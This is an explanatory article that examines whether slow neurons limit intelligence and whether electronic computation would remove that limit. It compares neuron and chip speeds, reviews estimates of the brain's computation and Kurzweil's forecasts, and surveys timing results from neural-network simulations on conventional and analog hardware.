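# Do Slow Neurons Limit Intelligence, and Would Electronic Computation Remove the Limit?

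## The argument from slow neurons and its four premises

According to the argument from slow neurons, the speed of nerve cells limits human intelligence, and a mind made of electronic parts would not have this limit. A nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to signal, while an electronic switch changes state in a small fraction of a billionth of a second. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil set out the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and later books on superintelligence (intellects far beyond the best human ones) repeat it in other forms. Critics reply that intelligence depends more on how a mind is organised and what it knows than on how fast its parts run.

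### Neurons, transistors and serial steps

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other neurons. When enough arrive close together, it fires a spike (or action potential), an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. The spike runs down the axon, a fibre that in some cells is very long, to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical signal, which the second converts back into an electrical one. The Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes per second and the fastest synaptic transmission at about a millisecond. By either measure, the brain can perform at most about a thousand basic operations in sequence each second. Luo allows for exceptions, such as neurons that pass current directly to their neighbours.

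A transistor is an electronic switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire transistors into circuits for logic and arithmetic, and most processors keep those circuits in step with a clock, a regular electrical beat. The clock rate is the number of beats per second, so a 2 gigahertz (GHz) processor has two billion beats per second. The brain has no master clock, so comparing it with a processor in hertz is imprecise.

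Component speed is how fast one neuron or transistor works, while whole-system speed is how fast the complete brain or machine finishes a task. They differ mostly because of how the work is arranged. Serial steps must follow one another because each needs the result of the last, as in calculating compound interest year by year. Parallelism means doing many operations at once, as when a thousand people each check one photograph for the same face. In Luo's example, a professional tennis player tracks a serve of up to 160 miles per hour, moves into place and returns the ball within a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for few serial steps, but parallel circuits in the retina extract the ball's position, direction and speed by the time the signal has crossed two or three synapses.

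Parallelism also makes up for inaccuracy. A single neuron represents a quantity to about one part in a hundred. If each cell's noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* cells has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so a neuron that averages 100 inputs is accurate to about one part in a thousand.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave most computers their basic design, had worked out much of this before he died. In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) estimated that neurons were 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than the vacuum tubes and transistors of the day, but had an advantage of 100 million to a billion times in volume and energy. He concluded that natural machinery favours many slow parts working at once, while artificial machinery favours fewer, faster parts working in turn. He also warned that serial and parallel work are not freely interchangeable,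 because some operations need the results of others, and that making a parallel procedure serial creates new demands on memory, since early results must be stored until later steps use them.

### What Kurzweil argued in 1999

Kurzweil makes the argument in chapter 6 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He starts from about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections, all working at the same time. He takes each connection to perform only about 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the whole brain. This total is the product of three rough averages and carries the errors of all three.

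On his account, the brain is enormously parallel but very slow. It is good at recognising patterns, where the work divides among many cells, and poor at long chains of sequential reasoning. He attributes the slowness to evolution, which extends existing designs and cannot start over, so brains have kept a form of electrochemical signalling that an engineer free to redesign them would have dropped. Electronic circuits are about a million times faster, so a machine that matched the brain's organisation could be just as parallel without being slow.

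In the book, Kurzweil says an intelligent machine needs formulas and knowledge as well as computation, so fast hardware alone would not make a machine intelligent. The formulas are general problem-solving methods, two of which he describes in an earlier magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992). One searches through every possible move, every reply to it and so on, which suits fast serial machines. The other is the neural network, which learns patterns by adjusting the connections between simple units. The column calls the architecture and organisation of computing resources "at least as important as the capacity itself" and notes that a human brain spends a couple of decades learning before it is of much use. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil calls processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and ranks the software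 of intelligence above it.

Kurzweil grants that architecture and knowledge matter, and differs from more sceptical writers mainly over how hard both are to get. He expected engineers to copy them from the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, and to have largely mastered the software by 2029. If the software takes much longer to develop than the hardware, a million-fold advantage in component speed, though real, may do little for a long time.

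Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had taken a similar view half a century earlier, when the speed gap was far smaller. Turing (1950) estimated that the machine parts of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated the difference as a margin of safety that could absorb "losses of speed arising in many ways". He thought that machines probably did not need to be any faster and that the problem was mainly one of programming.

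### Later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put speed first among the hardware advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He writes that neurons peak at about 200 Hz, seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz. He concludes that nothing the brain does in under a second can involve much more than a hundred sequential operations. Many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to split into parallel parts, so he argues that a mind that combined the brain's ability to match patterns with fast serial processing could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently.

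Bostrom also compares communication speeds. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres per second or less, while electronic processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain cannot exceed about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

Bostrom also distinguishes kinds of superintelligence, two of which matter here. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, following Bostrom's book). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). The argument from slow neurons leads most directly to the speed kind. Bostrom's earlier short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) says that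 better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict than raw speed and may be even more important.

The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they give their arithmetic in the book's online supplement, on the page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, and they say the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. A transistor can therefore switch at least ten million times between two spikes. Even if reproducing one spike took 1,000 switchings, each dependent on the one before, an electronic mind would think 10,000 times faster than a human one.

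Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 1,000 covers only the information that a spike carries. It does not cover simulating a neuron in chemical detail, or the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how many steps that computation needs, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were well over a thousand. They also describe a simpler device in which each neuron is either on or off and the rules for the next moment are wired permanently into the circuit. It would run at transistor speed, but it could not learn and would probably be too crude to do a brain's work. They want a bound on what physics allows, from which we can infer little about how fast any particular chip would run a mind.

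The estimates of the gap between components have grown over the decades:

| Source | Neuron | Electronic part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | no figure | no figure | about 1,000 |
| von Neumann, 1958 | about 15 milliseconds to recover | a millionth to a ten-millionth of a second | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 200 calculations per second | no figure | 1 million |
| Bostrom, 2014 (AI Impacts) | 200 hertz | 2 GHz | 10 million |
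| Luo, 2018 (Nautilus) | 1,000 operations per second | 10 billion operations per second | 10 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | about 100 spikes per second | billions of switchings per second | at least 10 million |

Most of the growth comes from the electronic side, but the choice of what to count matters too. Bostrom and Luo reach the same ratio, although their figures for both neurons and electronics differ fivefold. Von Neumann noticed that a signal crosses a synapse in a few tenths of a millisecond, while the neuron needs about 15 milliseconds to recover fully, and he chose the recovery time as the more significant measure. If he had used the crossing time, most of the gap he found would have disappeared.

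### The four premises

For the conclusion to follow, four separate claims have to hold:

1. Neurons are far slower than electronic components.
2. Evolution's way of working keeps them slow, and not some advantage that slowness brings.
3. Speed limits intelligence.
4. Electronics can run the relevant computation faster than the brain does.

The fourth premise does not follow from the first, because a machine with fast parts can still be much slower than a brain. Kurzweil's own figures from 1992 illustrate this. The Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer of the time, handled 128 million connection computations per second. He put it at 150 million times slower than the brain, although its circuits were about a million times faster than neurons. In his figures, the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second. A circuit a million times faster performs 200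 million per second, but a single circuit would have to do the work of all 100 trillion connections in turn. To be as fast as its parts allow, an electronic brain would need an enormous number of circuits working together, and it would have to move data between them quickly enough to keep them busy.

Another question is which kind of computation is relevant. In a foreword to von Neumann's book, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland write that a brain built as a serial digital computer would be "a computational tortoise", and that the real brain avoids this because it is a massively parallel analog machine. (An analog machine works with continuously varying quantities, while a digital one works with separate values such as 0 and 1.) The Understanding Society blog post *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) objects that von Neumann himself credited parallelism and made no strong claim for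 the analog part. The dispute matters for an electronic copy because, if graded signals inside each cell carry out much of the computation, a faithful digital version needs many more operations per spike than an on-off model would.

Someone could drop the claim about evolution and still believe in fast electronic minds. The claim matters because it bears on whether neurons are slow by accident or because of a trade-off. If they are slow because faster neurons would use too much energy, for instance, then a fast machine would face a similar energy demand unless it could find a way around it. Von Neumann's energy figures make that possibility at least worth considering. But a machine can draw far more power than a brain can, so even a real trade-off might limit machines much less than it limits brains.

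The claim that speed limits intelligence is the least technical of the four and probably the most contested. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks, discussing Bostrom, objects that speed alone cannot be enough, since very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades without becoming superintelligences (Wilks 2019). His example shows that speed is not sufficient, as Kurzweil had also acknowledged. But a speed superintelligence can by definition do what a human mind does, and no calculator can. The objection therefore leaves open whether a mind that has everything else it needs would gain much from running faster.

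### What a ceiling could mean

Whether electronic computation would help depends on what kind of limit slow neurons are supposed to impose. "Limit" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It may mean how soon an answer comes. In this sense speed helps almost by definition, because if every part of a process runs ten times faster, the answer arrives in a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. However, the gain shrinks when the process has to wait for something outside itself.

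Intelligence may also mean what a mind can solve before a deadline or within a lifetime. At the 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an illustration, one day would hold about 27 years of thought, and a forty-year career would pass in about a day and a half. A mind that fast could solve problems that no one now finishes, provided that they yield to more thinking of the same kind. More computing power does not always make a mind faster, however. Kurzweil predicted in 1992 that a personal computer of 2040 could simulate 10,000 brains at 10,000 times human speed, or a single mind at 100 million times human speed. The second option assumes that the hardware for simulating 10,000 brains can be used to make one brain faster. By von Neumann's rule about serial steps, this is possible only for work that divides into independent parts.

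Intelligence may instead mean what a mind can understand at all, and the argument from speed is much less certain in this sense. Bostrom lists limits of the brain that are not directly related to slow parts, such as a working memory that holds only four or five items at once. A faster brain with the same working memory would hold no more. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach a human insight, and his doubt concerns intelligence in this sense.

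One reply uses Turing's proof that a very simple machine, given enough time and memory, can compute whatever any other computer can. A patient person with enough paper can carry out the same steps by hand, so on this view a problem "beyond" human understanding is only one that takes too long, and the third ceiling is just a case of the second. But a person could follow every step correctly without understanding the result. In *Superintelligence 5*'s summary, Bostrom takes a position between these two. He holds that the kinds of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually produce the others, so a mind that was only faster might use its extra time to design a better one.

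## Measurements of neurons and electronic circuits

Neurons are far slower than electronic components. Neural signals and chip operations both pass through several stages that take different amounts of time, so the ratio between their speeds can be tens of thousands or a hundred million, depending on which stages one compares.

### The stages of a neural signal

At a synapse, a chemical signal from the sending cell opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, and a small current flows. At fast excitatory synapses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, this current rises within about a millisecond and fades over the next few.

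One such input rarely makes the cell fire. The membrane stores charge and also leaks it, so the cell's voltage lags behind the incoming current. The membrane time constant, τ, measures this lag, and it is typically 10 to 20 milliseconds in cortical cells. If a steady current would eventually raise the voltage by *V*, the voltage has risen by *V*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) after time *t*. The cell therefore reaches its firing threshold θ at

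*t* = τ ln(*V*/(*V* − θ)).

With τ at 10 milliseconds, an input that would eventually carry the cell to twice its threshold takes about 7 milliseconds to make it fire. An input five times as strong takes about 1 millisecond. Strong input can therefore make the build-up much shorter than the time constant. The constant also varies between cells. Kempter, Gerstner and colleagues assumed 2 milliseconds for fast auditory neurons in their model, which is still four times the period of a 2 kilohertz tone.

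A neuron cannot fire again during the millisecond-long spike or for a moment afterwards. For several milliseconds more, it needs a stronger input than usual to fire. This refractory period sets the neuron's maximum firing rate.

The spike then travels along the axon. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* gives speeds of about 1 metre per second for bare axons and 10 metres per second for small myelinated ones, which are wrapped in insulating membrane. The spike jumps between regularly spaced gaps in the wrapping. A thicker axon also conducts faster, but quadrupling the diameter only doubles the speed. The squid's giant axon, which is up to a millimetre thick, reaches about 20 metres per second. Myelinated human axons approach that speed with a diameter of a few thousandths of a millimetre. At these speeds a signal takes about 10 to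 20 milliseconds to cross the brain. Bostrom's figure of 120 metres per second is a maximum, and most axons inside the brain are much slower.

At the far end, the signal has to cross the next synapse. Cochrane and colleagues allow about 2 milliseconds for a chemical synapse, twice Luo's figure for the fastest ones. Electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, respond in about a tenth of a millisecond or less. Cochrane and colleagues regard the extra delay at chemical synapses as a trade-off for learning, which they say happens through changes at the synapses.

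Between neighbouring cells, these delays add up to roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage. Groups of neurons can respond faster than the slow build-up in a single cell suggests. Volgushev (2016) reports that populations of cortical neurons change their firing rate within 1 to 3 milliseconds of a change in input, and that their spikes can follow signals of up to 300 to 1,000 hertz. This requires background activity, among other things. In a large population that is already active, some cells are always close to threshold, so a small extra input makes a few of them fire almost at once. Volgushev concludes that the basic time unit of cortical computation is 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is probably the best case for the brain.

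Neurons rarely fire near these limits, probably partly because spikes use a lot of energy. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for neurons across the whole brain. A neuron with a low average rate can still respond quickly. Peak rates and delays affect how many serial steps the brain can take, while average rates affect how much total work it does.

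### The stages of an operation on a chip

The basic unit of a processor is the logic gate, a group of a few transistors whose output depends on its inputs. A gate in a modern chip switches in roughly 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A signal typically passes through a chain of ten to twenty gates within one clock cycle, and the chip stores the result before the next cycle begins. A cycle lasts 250 picoseconds at 4 GHz.

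Signals in a chip's long wires travel well below the speed of light because of the wire's resistance and the charge it must hold. Even with amplifiers along the way, a signal takes about 100 picoseconds per millimetre, a speed of about 10 million metres per second. Crossing a chip two centimetres wide therefore takes about 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or eight cycles at 4 GHz, so designers place circuits close together when they must exchange results quickly.

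Fetching data usually takes longer than computing with it. The cache, a small store next to the processor, can deliver a number in about a nanosecond. Main memory, which is on separate chips, takes roughly 80 nanoseconds, or 320 cycles of a 4 GHz processor. Birkoben and Kohlstedt write in *Matter & Mind Matter* (2022) that clock rates have improved faster than memory access over the past few decades, so moving data now takes more time than arithmetic. They attribute this to the design in which a processor and a separate memory exchange data in sequence.

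The following ratios use these round figures:

| Comparison | Brain | Chip | Ratio | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | spike, 1 millisecond | logic gate, 10 picoseconds | 100 million | the shortest event in each system |
| Clock | spike, 1 millisecond | cycle at 4 GHz, 0.25 nanoseconds | 4 million | a spike with one simple processor step |
| Signal travel | 1 to 10 metres per second | 10 million metres per second | 1 to 10 million | speed along an axon and along a long wire on a chip |
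| Memory access | chemical synapse, 2 milliseconds | main memory, 80 nanoseconds | 25,000 | the time to use one stored connection strength |

The memory comparison is the loosest of these because the brain has no separate memory. Each synapse stores the strength of its connection and applies it in the same place, and all synapses can do this at once. A conventional computer stores the strength as a number and has to move it to the processor before using it. The ratio is still 25,000, so the premise holds, but this is far below the millions usually cited in the argument from slow neurons.

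### Why clock rates levelled off

Processor clocks sped up about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from tens of megahertz to the 3.8 GHz of Intel's fastest Pentium 4. Heat was the main obstacle to further increases, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

A switching circuit's power use is roughly proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the charge it can hold per volt, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. For decades engineers shrank transistors by some factor *k* in each generation, reduced *C* and *V* by the same factor, and raised *f* by *k*. The power per transistor then fell by *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fitted into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stayed about the same, and higher speed required no extra cooling.

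By the mid-2000s the voltage had reached about one volt and could not fall much further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With *V* fixed, shrinking a transistor and raising its clock rate leaves its power unchanged, but *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area. A typical *k* of 1.4 would have doubled the heat per square millimetre in every generation. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock rate and used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once.

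Since then, growth has come from parallelism. Processors gained several cores (complete processing units on one chip), and graphics processors gained thousands of simple arithmetic units to compute millions of pixels at a time. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080 of 2020 has 8,704 of these units running at about 1.7 GHz, less than half the clock rate of the 2004 Pentium. If each unit completes one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the card performs about 30 trillion operations per second. This parallelism brings electronics somewhat closer to the arrangement that von Neumann thought natural for brains.

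The plateau also casts doubt on some of the larger forecasts. Kurzweil predicted a single mind running at 100 million times human speed by 2040. At that speed, each 5-millisecond neural step would have to finish in 50 picoseconds, which is a fifth of a clock cycle at 4 GHz, or enough time for about five gates to switch in sequence.

### Why a clock cycle does not do a neuron's work

A neuron combines many inputs in each step. AI Impacts calculates from whole-brain totals that a neuron has an average of 3,600 to 6,400 connections, counting both incoming and outgoing ones, so about 1,800 to 3,200 are inputs. A processor core that handles one input per cycle needs about 2,500 cycles to combine them. At 4 GHz that takes about 0.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), so one core could simulate a step of one simplified neuron about 8,000 times faster than the 5-millisecond biological step. This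 advantage is about 2,500 times smaller than a comparison of the biological step with a single clock cycle would suggest. At one core per neuron, a whole brain would need about 100 billion such cores.

Memory delays can shrink the speed advantage further. If the core had to fetch each of the 2,500 connection strengths separately from main memory, at 80 nanoseconds each, the same step would take 0.2 milliseconds, only 25 times faster than the neuron. Real processors avoid most of this delay by fetching numbers in large blocks and starting the next fetch before the last has finished. A program can also skip every connection whose sending cell has not fired, which saves a lot of computation because the brain's average firing rates are low. But a more realistic neuron, with signals that interact in its branches before they reach the cell body, would need many more operations per input. These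 figures give only a rough estimate of a full network's speed, and engineers have since measured the speed of simulated circuits and language models directly.

### The hundred-step constraint

The slowness of neurons also limits how the brain can be organised. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew attention to this in the early 1980s, and the later Rochester report *Computing with structured connectionist networks* puts it in simple terms. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neural elements have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second leaves room for

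500 ÷ 5 = 100 serial steps,

while the best AI programs of the day took millions of steps on such tasks. If the brain gets by with a hundred, it must do an enormous amount of work within each one.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, drew the stronger conclusion that the brain's connections must encode what it knows fairly directly. An ordinary computer keeps knowledge in a passive memory until a general-purpose processor looks it up and interprets it. Feldman argued that this scheme would be too slow by many orders of magnitude if its parts were neurons. Parallelism cannot fully make up for slow parts, because some tasks would need too many neurons. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, so detecting lines by assigning one neuron to every possible pair of points would take a trillion neurons, ten times as many as the brain has. Individual neurons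 also cannot send each other complicated messages in the time available. Feldman put the capacity of a cell firing 100 times per second at about five bits, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet.

The figure of one hundred is approximate. Volgushev's 1 to 3 milliseconds would allow about 170 to 500 steps in half a second. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) describe a slower measure, the time a neuron needs to give most of its information about an image, which may be a few tens of milliseconds in tasks such as recognising faces. If every stage had to wait 25 milliseconds for the one before, only 20 would fit. That is probably too low, because a stage can start work on the first spikes to arrive. The eye and the muscles that produce the answer also take up some of the half-second, which reduces all of these counts. Anything from 20 to 500 is still thousands of times smaller than a million.

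An introductory philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong raises two objections to using this argument against classical AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. The first is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is a single action for the user, but the computer carries out many operations to print each letter. The second is that a classical program need not do everything in sequence. Both objections are fair and narrow the conclusion. The constraint still rules out any account in which the brain recognises a picture through a million neuron-level operations that each depend on the one before, but it allows for symbols and rules if the brain can apply them in parallel.

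The limit on serial steps doesn't apply to slow thinking in the same way either. Someone who spends ten minutes on a chess position has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. But a single conscious step of reasoning probably involves many neural ones. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose that each mental step is a massively parallel computation that feeds a slow, serial system for choosing what to do next. If such a step took 100 milliseconds, the chess player would have time for only 6,000. This account fits Kurzweil's view that slow neurons handicap long chains of reasoning much more than recognition.

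### How much computation the brain performs

The low average firing rate changes Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's total computation considerably. His 200 calculations per second correspond to a connection that resets every 5 milliseconds and starts again immediately, which is close to a maximum. If a connection does its work only when a spike arrives, the average rate is the better one to use:

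10¹⁴ connections × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ events per second.

This is 100 to 2,000 times lower than his total of 2 × 10¹⁶. AI Impacts makes the same kind of calculation with 180 to 320 trillion synapses and gets 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴.

The AI Impacts figure measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark that times a search through a huge random network of points and links, or edges. A spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. AI Impacts chose this unit because the number of signals passing between neurons is much easier to estimate than the number of operations inside them, and because communication probably limits both brains and large computers. The best machine in the benchmark's November 2014 ranking, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside the range for the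 brain.

The comparison has weak points, most of which AI Impacts acknowledges. Busy neurons may have more or fewer synapses than quiet ones, in which case the average firing rate across synapses would differ from the average across cells. The benchmark's networks have only about 32 links per point, while the brain has thousands per neuron. The largest uncertainty is probably the computation inside each cell, which the estimate leaves out. If each arriving spike set off 100 operations there, the total from Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections would rise to between 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That range would include his original figure, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

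Kurzweil later lowered his estimate. On the website of *How to Create a Mind*, he says that in *The Singularity Is Near* he derived about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, but used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. The roboticist Hans Moravec also arrived at 10¹⁴. He took the computing power that engineers had needed to reproduce one part of the visual system and scaled it up to the whole brain, without using spike counts.

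| Estimate | Per second | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | every connection at 200 calculations per second |
| Kurzweil's connections at average rates | 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | one event per arriving spike |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | synapses times average firing rate |
| Moravec (How to Create a Mind) | 10¹⁴ | scaling up from visual processing |
| Kurzweil, later (How to Create a Mind) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | derived 10¹⁴, with a margin |

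The agreement around 10¹⁴ is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the estimates count different things. A spike crossing a synapse is comparable to a calculation in a vision program only if the two do about the same amount of useful work, and nobody has shown that they do.

### The forecast for 2020

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he gives the same figure as "20 million billion" and expects this to take about twenty years. In the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he predicts half as much, 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations per second, for the same price at around the same date.

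Nvidia's RTX 3080, launched in September 2020 at $699, is a fair test because few products of that year offered more arithmetic for the money. It performs 30 trillion operations per second, or about 43 trillion per $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer. The 1999 target is nearly 500 times higher, and the 10-quadrillion target is more than 200 times higher. Neural networks can often use less precise arithmetic, however. With 8-bit numbers, which distinguish only 256 values, the card's specialised circuits perform about 240 trillion operations per second, which reduces the shortfall against the 1999 target to a factor of about 60.

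The forecast therefore failed as stated, although the same hardware passes Kurzweil's later minimum of 10¹⁴ if 8-bit operations count. Supercomputers had passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2013, but they cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so he was wrong more about the price than about what electronics could do. The price of computation has fallen slowly since 2020. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion standard operations per second, only about a quarter more per dollar than the 2020 card.

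Counting operations alone also overstates what the hardware can do, because a brain-sized network has to be stored in memory and read from it. At one byte for each of 100 trillion connections, the connection strengths alone would fill 100 terabytes. An RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 10,000 cards, at a price of about $7 million. Each card can move 760 gigabytes per second between its memory and processors (its memory bandwidth). If each synaptic event required reading one byte, a single card could handle about 760 billion events per second. AI Impacts' estimates for the brain are 24 to 840 times higher.

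## Trials of whole networks on electronic hardware

The fourth premise is that electronics can run the relevant computation faster than the brain. Engineers have tested it by timing simulations of networks of neurons. They report the real-time factor, which is the machine time a simulation needs divided by the biological time it covers. A factor of 10 means that one second of brain activity takes ten seconds to compute, and a factor below 1 means that the simulation runs faster than the brain. If whole networks kept the full speed advantage that electronic components have over neurons, the factor would be about one ten-millionth.

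### Simulated brain tissue

In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion simple neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain, and 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times as long as the activity itself.

Much of the later progress has been made with a far smaller network. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The synapses have fixed strengths, so the network does not learn. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this microcircuit became a standard test. It is the smallest model that gives every neuron a realistic number of connections,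 and at first it took several minutes to simulate one second of activity.

The table shows results that Senk and colleagues collected, followed by the current record. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set that record on chips from the British company Graphcore and reported it in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026).

| Year | Hardware for the microcircuit | Real-time factor |
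|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for neural simulation | 20 |
| 2018 | 12 server nodes | 2.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with better software | 1 |
| 2021 | one graphics card | 0.7 |
| 2022 | two server nodes | 0.53 |
| 2023 | one newer graphics card | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 chips with rewirable circuits | 0.05 |
| 2026 | four Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

SpiNNaker became twenty times faster in a year on the same type of chip because its engineers found a better way to divide the work. Ordinary computers improved too, and Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the microcircuit faster than real time on a conventional server node. They wanted the speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in living tissue.

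The best result, 22.7 times biological speed, is for a network about a millionth the size of the human brain. Whole-brain-scale simulations are still slower than the brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from the same project, reports 118.8 seconds for a rate of 30 times per second. The model also had fewer connections per neuron than a real brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, its neurons had an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex and only 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum.

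A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex had fewer neurons but modelled each in more detail. It covered 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and its developers reported that each biological second took about 32 seconds to compute. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest network so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which ran on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The paper reports how efficiently the program used the machine but gives no real-time factor, so the run shows that a computer can hold a network with as many synapses as a human brain, but not how fast it can simulate one.

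### Why communication sets the pace

These simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In each step, the processors update their neurons, collect the new spikes, send them to the other processors and add the right connection strengths to the receiving neurons. Some connections in the microcircuit have a delay of only one step, so the processors have to exchange spikes after every step.

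Each step requires very little arithmetic. The microcircuit's 77,000 neurons fire 3.2 times per second on average, so about 25 fire in each step. Each spike reaches about 3,880 neurons, so a step requires roughly 96,000 additions. Schöfmann and colleagues divided these among 35,328 threads (separate streams of instructions), or 2.7 additions per thread. Yet at 22.7 times biological speed, a step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 clock cycles.

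Most of those cycles go to handling spikes. Delivering spikes takes the largest share of the time, because the program must look up each spike's connections, which are scattered through memory. Updating the neurons takes the smallest share. No thread can start the next step until the slowest has finished, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread has 5 to 14 times the average load, depending on how they divide the network. They chose Graphcore's chips because each of the 1,472 cores on a chip has its own small local memory, which avoids the long wait for external memory. But when they doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times biological speed, because the extra chips added more communication time than they saved in computing time.

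Neuroscientists would like to reach 100 times biological speed, which would leave one microsecond per simulation step. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older supercomputer network and about 0.5 on a modern one. Graphics processors take at least 2.5 microseconds to start each new piece of work. One popular program starts four pieces per step, so it cannot run much faster than ten times biological speed, however fast the arithmetic is.

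The same problem is worse in larger machines. Each LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations per second, so the 18,432 nodes that Feng and colleagues used could together perform 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Their simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. The average message between processes was only 357 bytes, while the network's links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages and sent many of them early, using the time that biological signals spend in transit. They also saved memory by recalculating connections for each spike instead of storing them, which makes sense only when computing capacity is plentiful and memory is scarce.

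### Analog chips

An analog chip avoids much of this because each neuron is a physical circuit. In BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, a capacitor charges and discharges as a cell membrane does, so no processor has to calculate the voltage step by step. All the neurons run at once, and the size of the network does not affect their speed. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the designers used large currents to make the circuits more precise. These currents charge the small capacitors quickly, so the model neurons run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than real ones. For the same reason, they cannot run slowly enough to interact with the outside world in real time.

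Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran a version of the microcircuit at about 10,000 times biological speed (*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2024). More than a year of biological time passed in 53 minutes, and the firing rates stayed close to those of a conventional simulation. The chip technology dates from 1999, so this speed didn't depend on recent advances in transistors.

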